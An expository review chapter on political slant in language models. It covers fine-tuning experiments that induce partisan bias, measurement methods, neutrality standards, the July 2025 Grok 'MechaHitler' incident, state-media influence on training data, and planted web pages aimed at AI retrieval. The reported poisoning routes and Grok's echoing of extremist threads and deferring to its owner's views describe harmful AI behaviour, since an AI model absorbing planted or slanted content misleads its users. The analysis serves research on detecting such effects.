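Later researchers tried to give chat models a political slant. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) started with posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and from Reddit forums classed as Democratic. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, scored each post 0 if it had no political content, 1 if it expressed the wrong ideology, and 2 or 3 if it expressed the intended one.

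For each post that passed, Llama wrote an instruction that the post could answer. A complaint about the president might become the answer to "Analyze the impact of President Biden's policies on the American economy and society." Supervised fine-tuning used these pairs of instructions and posts. Llama then wrote two new answers to each instruction, one for each political side, to form a preference pair for direct preference optimisation.

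Training on the posts without instructions did little to move the model in the intended direction. But using posts as answers also passed on their faults. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, one tuned model strongly agreed, but its reason was that unemployment is the sign of a bad economy. Preference tuning produced fluent paragraphs, but Llama had written that training text, using the posts only as starting points.

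Preference pairs can teach a model how to choose sources as well as which political position to take. In one right-leaning pair, the question is how to make sure sources are credible. The preferred answer relies on institutions that share the speaker's values, along with Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair makes a partisan choice of sources more likely relative to cross-checking.

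The evidence that PoliTune works is rather limited. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to five prompts, two of which are identical. The rest of the evidence comes from the Political Compass test.

For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado built three versions of GPT-3.5. Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on publications such as *The Atlantic* and books by left-leaning writers, and RightWingGPT on *National Review* and similar sources. The training data for both also included synthetic answers. DepolarizingGPT used material from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank that tries to integrate left and right, and synthetic answers based on its principles. On political quizzes, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT moved in the intended directions, and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre.

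The table compares the amounts of training data in these studies and two others discussed below.

| Study | Aim | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| PoliTune | Right-leaning | 9,000 instructions with posts, or 2,800 preference pairs |
| PoliTune | Left-leaning | 11,000 instructions with posts, or 2,300 preference pairs |
| Rozado | Right-leaning | 31,848 passages (6.8 million tokens) |
| Rozado | Left-leaning | 34,434 passages (7.6 million tokens) |
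| Rozado | Depolarising | 14,293 passages (17.1 million tokens) |
| He and colleagues | Imitate either side on request | 9.4 million tweets |
| Graham and colleagues | Give slanted economic advice | 200 questions and answers |

These figures are what each team used, not the minimum needed. The teams also used different tests, so the table can't show that preference pairs are more efficient than essays. Cost is no obstacle, since PoliTune trained its adapters on a single graphics processor.

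### Effects on subjects outside the training data

PoliTune and Rozado both trained and tested their models on politics, so their results provide little evidence of how far a slant spreads. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used a narrower training subject, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

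They measured the shift on other subjects as the change in a judge's average score:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

The right-leaning economics model moved right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning one moved left. The effect extended to questions about holidays and food, but not to every category. A smaller set of 62 practical finance questions had a similar effect. Scores on school mathematics stayed within one point of the original, so an ordinary check for forgetting would not have revealed the change.

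Training on answers about musical taste also shifted a model's political slant. Graham and colleagues trained one model on 100 answers that favoured country music. Its extremity score on prompts designed to draw out hard-right views was 0.65, compared with 0.09 for the original model.

Some of the extremity may come from a general loss of caution. The right-leaning economics model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones, so it became about equally likely to follow leading questions in either direction. The left-leaning model's score rose mainly on the hard-left prompts, from 0.11 to 0.37. But a general loss of caution can't explain why the two models moved in opposite directions on ordinary subjects, and that result is the stronger evidence that ideology spreads.

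The researchers also compared fine-tuning with placing examples in the prompt. Prompting shifted answers in the same direction but by less, and they call the difference amplification. Part of the difference may come from the number of examples, since the prompt held only five, while fine-tuning went through all 200 four times.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected a model tuned to favour coastal teams to become more liberal and one tuned to favour Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and with no clear direction. A model may not learn the cultural association that seems obvious to an American researcher, so a developer has to test for a political shift instead of predicting it.

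A cultural tuning dataset about local music, food or workplace advice may change a model's political answers even if it contains no politics. None of the cultural projects described earlier reports testing for this effect.

### Anticipating how communities react

A slanted model also has legitimate uses. A health agency could use one to see how different communities might respond to an announcement about masks before publishing it. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B for this kind of task on 4.7 million tweets from each side of American politics. They inferred each user's politics from the political accounts that user followed. Each training instruction asked for a liberal or a conservative perspective, so one model could produce both.

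The tweets dated from January 2019 to April 2020. He et al. then asked the model for reactions to issues such as abortion and compared them with real tweets from 2022, which makes this a fair test of whether the model can anticipate reactions.

The model apparently learned the tone of political tweets better than the differences between the two sides. On five abortion topics, the divergence between the emotions in its liberal tweets and those in real ones fell from an average of 1.78 to 0.35, where 0 would be a perfect match. The divergence also fell for conservative tweets. But the model became less accurate at reproducing which side expressed more of each emotion, falling from 71 to 57 per cent on a separate measure.

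Predictions of each side's stance did not improve either. Average accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent across the abortion topics and six others from tweets by members of Congress. The paper's figures for COVID-19, which show large gains, can't be right. With three possible stances, accuracy on a topic can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, but the paper gives figures such as 80 and 90. The COVID-19 figures nearly match the paper's results for moral values, so they were probably copied by mistake.

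Over 90 per cent of the tweets contained no recognised name of a person, place or organisation, so their instructions specified a political side but no subject. That may be why the model learned tone better than positions. When such a model is used to prepare an announcement, its output is best treated as a list of possible reactions to check with real people.

Fine-tuning on partisan text can also produce models that imitate human partisans. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues, 2025), 16 people rated replies from a model tuned on partisan Reddit threads as slightly more credible than human replies (3.87 against 3.71 out of 5). The test covered replies to only ten comments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

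### Questionnaires, open answers and refusals

Most of these studies rely on quizzes written for people. Rozado gave 11 such quizzes to 24 chat models in December 2023 and January 2024, running each quiz ten times per model. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social scale, both left of centre. Nearly all the quizzes gave left-of-centre results, but the Nolan Test placed most of the models in the centre.

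A quiz usually forces a model to choose an answer, though. Röttger and colleagues found that models answer the Political Compass differently when they can write freely, according to *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025). Wachter and colleagues therefore let models respond in their own words to 105 statements about American politics and counted how often they refused to take a position. ChatGPT 3.5 did so 92.55 per cent of the time and a small Llama model 55 per cent.

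Rozado's procedure could hide a model's tendency to avoid taking a position, because it repeated a question up to ten times until the model gave a usable answer. If a model avoided a position on 92.55 per cent of attempts, and each attempt was independent, it would still answer 54 per cent of questions within ten attempts. The quiz would then record a slant based on answers that users would rarely see.

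To treat refusal and slant separately, Wachter and colleagues used a formula from educational testing:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's general tendency to avoid responding to political statements, β is the level of that tendency at which a model would refuse to respond to a given statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates cautious models from outspoken ones. A second formula estimates the slant of the remaining answers. The approach is sensible, but the estimates rest on only six models, and 105 replies from one model can't be treated like replies from 105 people.

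Their conclusion that ordinary chat models are far less ideological than earlier studies suggested goes too far, because a model that often refuses to answer may still be slanted when it does answer. Open-ended answers can also be slanted. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* summarises later work by Röttger and colleagues in which models' writing on debated issues was closer to the views of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

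Political fine-tuning also reduces refusals. ChatGPT's refusal rate fell to 0.42 per cent after left-leaning tuning and 1.66 per cent after right-leaning tuning. Some opinions that seem new in a tuned model could therefore be tendencies it already had but refused to express.

Asking users whether a chatbot is neutral isn't a reliable test. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Messer, who found that people see output as more objective when it agrees with their own politics. A company that adjusted a model until its users called it neutral could end up with one that agrees with most of them.

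### Two tests with different rankings

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* tested whether chatbots gave balanced answers to political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had earlier published its own test of even-handedness, and Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* lists the scores.

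| Developer | Anthropic's test: even-handed | *Washington Post* test: only left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek | – | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | – | 50% (Arya) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4) | – |

Google's model does best in both tests, and in the *Post*'s it presented both sides 93 per cent of the time. Otherwise the tests give very different impressions, perhaps partly because the *Post* tested later versions of the models. The tests also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax when asked for each, but still give only the arguments for it when asked an open question.

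The *Post*'s percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, each answer was worth more than three percentage points, and Claude and Grok differed by one answer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result of its own test, although it published a ranking that placed two competitors above Claude. It also acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

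### Why a measured slant does not reveal its cause

Rozado could not determine whether the leftward slant came from pretraining or from later tuning. Base models, which have had only pretraining, scored close to the centre, but so did random answers. The base models' replies were often incoherent, and human and automatic readings of them matched only 56 per cent of the time. Random noise pulls an average towards the centre, so it could have hidden a real slant.

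Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled open datasets used to train three model families and had other language models classify the documents by political leaning. In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In Dolci Instruct, a dataset used for supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was about 6.3 to 1, although only 2.6 per cent of its documents had a clear leaning.

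The researchers then tested the models on 239 policy statements, using 72 versions of each statement and asking each version 30 times. The positions in the data and in the models' answers were strongly correlated across eight policy areas (r = 0.88), and most base models already showed these positions. Pretraining is therefore a plausible source of them, but the pretraining datasets were too politically similar to show whether a model trained on different politics would answer differently. Feng and colleagues did vary the politics of the text, but only with small models that are now very old.

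Rozado mentions other possible causes, including annotators' instructions, prevailing cultural norms, and synthetic training data from ChatGPT, which may have passed its slant to competitors. Terry's sports-fan example shows that a model's political answers can shift without any political text. Companies can also intervene directly. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave left-leaning answers on many subjects but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches the public position of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to change significantly as politics in Washington shifted, but neither result shows what xAI did.

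Studies of models' internal activations have not settled the question. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the activations of a Llama chat model that separates the two parties. Given one tweet from each party, the method ranked them correctly 94.5 per cent of the time. Strengthening or removing this direction changed the model's output. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a similar intervention shifted the internal partisan scores of a base model and its chat version by the same amount, but the base model wrote partisan text while the chat version still wrote balanced text.

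The two results are hard to reconcile, since both chat models had been through alignment training. In either case, even a perfectly neutral model would need an internal difference between the parties to recognise who is speaking, so such a difference is not in itself a slant.

### Rival standards of neutrality

Developers have to decide what neutral means before they can remove a slant. The simplest standard is a score in the middle of a political quiz. Rozado points out that a model can get that score by giving moderate answers throughout, as DepolarizingGPT did, or by giving contradictory answers that cancel out, as the base models did. The political center also differs between countries, and Feng and colleagues note that the Political Compass concentrates on Western debates. Moderation is also a political position, and the one used for DepolarizingGPT was developed by a particular think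 tank.

Refusal avoids taking sides and is easy to check. But it doesn't help a British user who wants to understand the argument over Brexit, and a model can hardly be sensitive to a society's disputes if it won't discuss them. Presenting both sides is more useful for disputes over values, but it misleads on factual ones such as the age of the Earth, which doesn't have two reasonable answers. Two sides are also too few in countries with many parties. Treating opposing requests equally doesn't require defining a political midpoint, though someone still has to decide which requests are opposites.

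A model could also give each view space in proportion to how many people in the population hold it. That suits a question about what people think, but doing so in every answer would give minority views less space just because fewer people hold them.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. One argument for the order is that citizens of every party pay for these systems and depend on them. Another is that it applied only to government purchases, not to what companies sell to the public. The main objection is that the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude, which takes a side in one of the disputes a neutral model is supposed to stay out of. Suppliers also have a reason to please the administration that is buying.

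China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, instead required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibited content that incites the overthrow of the state. This standard requires conformity rather than neutrality, and it discourages developers from letting a model explain disputes that the state would rather not discuss. Supporters can argue that a government is entitled to protect public order and that developers know whose values apply. However, a model built under one government's rules does not become neutral when it is used elsewhere, as DeepSeek's 70 per cent in the *Post*'s test shows.

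## Keeping a model current without importing errors or planted content

Laws and meanings keep changing after a developer finishes collecting data. Training text that ends in December 2025 would not cover Queensland's restriction of "from the river to the sea" in March 2026, so a protester in Brisbane who asks the model whether the chant is legal there might get an outdated answer.

Changes in language are harder to notice than a missing law, because the model usually produces an answer anyway. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested models on queer slang and found that, without context, they gave words like "bear" (a burly, hairy gay man) their ordinary meaning. When given a rare coinage, they sometimes flagged it as unfamiliar, but they also treated it as a misspelling or invented a definition. They had little trouble with well-established expressions such as "coming out".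 A new sense of an old word is therefore more likely to mislead users than a rare coinage, since nothing in the answer warns them of the mistake.

Reclaimed slurs have their new meaning only when some speakers use them. Chance and colleagues found that models consistently interpreted posts containing these slurs as if outsiders had written them. The models disagreed most with annotators about the n-word when both were told to assume that the author belonged to the group.

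### Measured decay

Most measurements of how models age come from hate-speech detection, where researchers have posts with dates and human labels. *HALTT* (2026), a project to build a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which classifiers did much worse on posts written far from their training period.

*ParsHate* (2026), which covers Persian posts from 2013 to 2022, gives an idea of the size of the drop. A leading model trained on recent posts scored above 88 (averaging F1 for hateful and harmless posts) on posts from 2020 to 2022, but only between the mid-50s and mid-60s on those from 2013 to 2015. Age may not be the only cause, since older posts can also differ in how researchers found and labelled them. Still, the result suggests that replacing old training data with new data can make a model worse at classifying older posts. Training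 on all the years together gave steadier results than training on recent posts. Training on a single year did worse overall, probably because one year contained too few examples.

A recent cutoff date doesn't solve the problem either. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on posts from 2017 to 2022. All of them had training data that ran to 2021 or later, yet most were worse at detecting hateful posts from the later years and better at recognising harmless ones. Both changes would result if the models flagged fewer of the later posts, perhaps because the insults were less familiar. A model's data on the last year or two before its cutoff is also likely to be thin, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. In another test, putting a new word into a sentence changed how some models classified it.

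Larger models handle new words better, but still not well. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) tested whether models could work out the meaning of a Chinese buzzword from posts that used it. Every method did notably worse on buzzwords that were not in the models' training data, which suggests that some of their apparent skill at reading posts is memory.

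### Four ways to update

A developer can retrain the model on newer text, swap in a new adapter, have the system retrieve current pages, or change the system prompt, which is the written instructions placed before every conversation. The times in the table are rough.

| Method | Time to take effect | Cost | Tracing a bad answer | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Highest | Hard, because new text mixes with old in the weights | Return to the older model and lose the other updates |
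| Replaceable adapter | Hours or days | Low to moderate | Possible for a dataset, hard for a single post | Remove the adapter |
| Retrieval | Minutes to days, depending on how often the system collects pages | Small, but recurs with each question | Easy if the system records what it fetched | Block the source, though copies may remain |
| Written instructions | Minutes | Lowest | Test the lines one by one, if the text is available | Delete the line |

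Retraining can change how a model uses thousands of words at once, which no list of instructions could. But it can also damage other abilities, as Xing and colleagues found when they trained models on popular tweets, and it is too slow for platforms that moderate posts. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), which deals with Chinese neologisms, argues that moderation systems need current knowledge but can't be retrained often. The project therefore has language models search for information about a new word before judging whether it is toxic.

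As a compromise, a developer could train an adapter on this year's posts and discard it next year without changing the base model. *Zhyper* and CultureManager used adapters to switch between cultures rather than dates, so their results don't show how well this would work.

Retrieval works well for facts that change over time, such as the state of the law in Queensland, but only if the system retrieves them at the right time. States United's *AI and Elections* found that systems which retrieve pages periodically were poor at tracking which candidates had filed for an American election. The systems also relied on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, for 12.3 per cent of the 3,481 links they cited.

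Errors can fall quickly. CyberScoop describes a nonprofit's tests of two free services in American swing states. In 2025, 6.9 per cent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's contained a verifiable error, such as the wrong candidates or polling place. Follow-up tests in three of the states in 2026 found none. That result doesn't extend to every service or language. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI products. Some answers were still outdated that October, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish.

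Written instructions work best for a narrow rule. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models moderate reclaimed slurs, used two prompts. One asked whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The other defined both terms and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word. It also explained that "derogatory" and "offensive" are not synonyms, since members of a group can disparage each other. Such definitions are easy to read and correct, but someone has to notice when usage changes. And if a model tends to treat authors as outsiders even when told otherwise, as Chance and colleagues found, one sentence of instruction may not fix this.

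Sometimes the easiest remedy is to leave the surrounding text in place. In the queer slang study, two models could not define "lesbotorium" on its own but inferred its meaning from a sentence that used it.

### Grok in July 2025

The faster a method takes in new posts, the less time there is to check them. Grok replies publicly in users' threads on X, so it takes their posts as input. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated stereotypes about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In one thread it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as someone celebrating the deaths of children in that month's Texas floods. NPR's reporters found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods.

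xAI, which develops Grok, published its explanation that Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the details. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code outside the model brought back a set of outdated instructions. These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours, or until about 3 pm the next day. By removing instructions and testing the results, xAI traced the behaviour to three of them. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply, and the third wanted it to answer like a human and be engaging. In xAI's account, Grok then put fitting in with the thread above its own values and reinforced whatever hatred was already there.

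The instruction about tone and context could have come from a project on cultural sensitivity, since developers want social data partly so that models will learn to pick up both. But recognising a thread's tone is a different skill from adopting it, and the instruction required the model to do both.

xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. Musk was less clear. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later, after hours of work on the system prompt, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces. That is hard to square with an account in which the underlying model was not at fault.

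Outside experts mostly suspected a combination of causes. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models learn from unfiltered web text and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. He also thought live information from the internet adds risk, and recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users baited into praising Hitler in 2016. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute put more weight on the instructions. In *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), he argues that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses.

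Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely than a change in the prompt. He reasoned in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a company would normally train a model not to write Nazi rhetoric instead of relying on one instruction to prevent it. He gave the interview before xAI's full explanation and was commenting on a recently added instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI deleted that line on 8 July but did not include it among the three instructions it blamed, and a version that demands empirical evidence later appeared in the revised prompt. Messing also stressed that nobody outside the company knew what was in the training data.

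xAI's experiments and the outsiders' suspicions can both be right. If removing three lines stopped the behaviour, the lines were necessary for it. That doesn't make them sufficient, because a model with firmer safety training might have refused to match an antisemitic thread whatever the prompt told it. Testing this would mean giving the same lines and threads to other models, and to versions of Grok with different training.

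The correction was fast, but it did not remove the posts that people had copied and joked about. Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). The company added an instruction not to trust outside sources about the bot's identity. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. To address this, xAI again changed the prompt first and announced that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

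Because instructions are easy to change, a single employee can also change them badly. Czopek lists two earlier incidents. In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI attributed the change to one employee. In May, an "unauthorized modification" led Grok to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when replying about baseball. xAI then promised to publish its prompts and require review of changes.

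### Two models choose candidates

Published prompts help outsiders only if they are complete. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested which candidates two models with web search would recommend in the American midterm elections. TechCrunch first reported the study, and Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises that report. The researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, through their developer interfaces, whom to vote for and told them to name one candidate without hedging.

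The researchers asked the models about each of 479 races three times, and the models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) worked out the full counts from Convovo's published data.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
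| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, the favoured party | 1,082 Democrats (97.4%) | 952 Republicans (91.7%) |
| Favoured party as a share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok recommended a Republican in 92 per cent of the races. This figure is often misread because it excludes every refusal, as the last row shows.

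The two models retrieved different sources before answering. Grok found nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but its results also included posts on X in 41 per cent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23 per cent. GPT's results drew heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, the last three of which have content deals with OpenAI. GPT tended to search for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

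At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 races without web access, this time giving the candidates' names. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in the other five races. Grok refused in 27 races and chose a Democrat in the other three. A later run of all 479 races gave a similar result, with Grok refusing all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, whereas for Grok "it really is the search pattern".

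That is convincing for GPT but less so for Grok. As 林 points out, the new questions changed two things at once, by removing search and listing the candidates with their parties. We also can't tell from a refusal which way a model would lean if it answered. And something led Grok to search for immigration and conservative voter guides in the first place, whether its training, its instructions or the search tool. Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not read. Parikh suspects hidden instructions, but the tokens could just as easily contain something routine, such as directions for using the search tool.

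The sources Grok uses also depend on the question. *Inside AI’s election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced how five models answered voters' questions about Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times*, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. A model may look for different pages when it is told to pick a side than when it is asked for information.

OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. The researchers confirmed that both companies' consumer apps had refused to answer the question, though Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple workarounds. The objection is fair for ordinary users but weaker for other companies' products, because developers build those on the same interface that Convovo tested. A forced vote is also a cruder measure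 of political slant than earlier tests, which relied mostly on questions about policies.

### State media in the training text

A voter guide at least names its publisher, and a user can see the link, whereas text in pretraining data loses its source. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examined what this means for media under government control. They combined six studies because no single one could connect a state's newspapers to a chatbot's answers.

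They first searched CulturaX, the web corpus in which Sahu and colleagues had found so much cultural content, for runs of five words that also appear in Chinese state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Much of this text is on ordinary websites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the general information environment.

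Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested commercial models for traces of it. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text.

The third study provides the strongest causal evidence. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13B on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time when prompted in Chinese. State-scripted news also had a larger effect than other Chinese text, so extra training in Chinese can't explain the whole change. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

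If commercial models had learned from the same material, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine annotators, who did not know which language each answer came from, rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Real users' questions produced the same pattern, as did questions about Russia and North Korea.

The last study compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with less press freedom, models answered more favourably about the government in the local language than in English, but there was little difference where the press was free. Messing, a co-author of the paper and one of Grok's critics, has since rerun the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. The newer models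 also completed far more of the state-media phrases, though they completed more of the general phrases too.

A correlation between countries can't isolate the influence of state media. Where the press is unfree, people also censor themselves, courts punish dissent and some citizens sincerely support the government, all of which make the available text more favourable to it. The Chinese training experiment shows that state articles can produce the effect, but not how much of the difference in other countries comes from them. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers suspect a by-product of ordinary training rather than deliberate manipulation.

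Regulation can also bias a model. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that models inherit from training data and restrictions that a government requires companies to build in. Both may affect DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Messing found to be the most favourable to China of nine current models, in English as well as Chinese. Chinese training text alone would be more likely to produce a difference between the model's English and Chinese answers.

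Adding text in a language to make a model more culturally sensitive may add a government's view along with the culture. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia who asks about Beijing's leaders could receive a more flattering answer than an English-speaking neighbour, only because the question was in Chinese.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data and believe they were the first to do so. They cite domains that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, and they also filter Russian text by topic. Russian law has effectively made it a crime to dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights, for example, so Russian web pages on the subject reflect the suppression of other views more than any consensus in society. This argument is sound, and it applies equally to posts about the war. But a model that has never read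 the official line will struggle to recognise it or to explain why a children's song led to a fine. Labelling such text with its source, as *PoliTok-DE* labels intolerant posts, would preserve that knowledge.

Blocking state media domains also misses copies of their articles on ordinary sites. Matching text against known articles can find these copies if they keep the original wording, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), an open collection of 118 million state media articles, gives developers much more to match against.

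### Sites built for models, and posts by machines

Some publishers now appear to write for models. In a warning quoted by Hendrix, McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media and optimise their pages for search engines, often to get false claims into AI systems. The warning is mainly evidence of what these operations intend, and their success is harder to establish.

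The 6,400 articles in the Llama experiment suggest that a modest amount of text can be enough, but they made up the extra training and came at the end of it. Judging by the match rate, CulturaX has about 190 million Chinese documents, so 6,400 planted ones would be about one in 30,000. An operation that small might have no measurable effect on general questions. A state's whole press has a far larger presence, which is one reason the results for state media don't transfer directly to a network of fake sites.

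Planted pages probably matter more for retrieval, where a system reads only a few pages at a time. If a system picked ten pages at random from those matching a question, and 1 per cent of the matches were planted, the chance of reading at least one planted page would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. On an obscure claim, planted pages might make up 30 per cent of the matches, which would raise the chance to 97 per cent. The system would not necessarily repeat what it read. Real search engines also favour established sites, which helps on well-covered subjects but much less on a rumour about a small community.

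According to CBS News, Musk has said that xAI removes text written by language models from Grok's training data to maintain its quality. But machine authorship may not be what makes such text harmful, since training on Reddit posts harmed Brach and colleagues' model almost as much as training on posts by AI agents did.

The larger risk may be that automated accounts distort the count of opinions. In the earlier formula, a group's share of a feed depends on how often its members post, and a program can post with no practical limit. If one account in a thousand is automated and posts 200 times as often as the others, those accounts write about 17 per cent of all posts. Removing exact duplicates won't help much once the operator uses a language model to reword each message. Capping the number of posts per account would help, at least until the operator opens more accounts.

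## Training for several viewpoints instead of one

Capping the number of posts per account is a crude form of reweighting, in which a developer gives some posts more weight than others so that the collection better resembles the population it describes. Reweighting addresses a skewed sample, which is the earliest fault in the process.

### Reweighting, and what it misses

Suppose a country with two equally large groups is debating whether to relax its rules on quiet Sundays. The first group writes 80 per cent of the posts, and 70 per cent of its posts support the change. The second group writes the other 20 per cent, and 20 per cent of its posts support the change. Raw support is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60 per cent. If the groups are weighted equally, support is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 45 per cent, so an apparent majority becomes a minority. In training, the developer would multiply the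 loss on each post by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the posts, which is 0.625 for the first group and 2.5 for the second. This weighting makes estimates of support less precise, because 1,000 weighted posts carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones.

The weights correct how much each group counts, but they can't correct for which of its members choose to post. Suppose 40 per cent of the second group supports the change, but its opponents post 2.7 times as often as its supporters. Its posts will show 20 per cent support, and they all get the same weight of 2.5. If the first group's posts do reflect its views, true support is 55 per cent. Reweighting has moved the estimate from five points too high to ten points too low. Only information about people who don't post, such as from a survey, would reveal the error.

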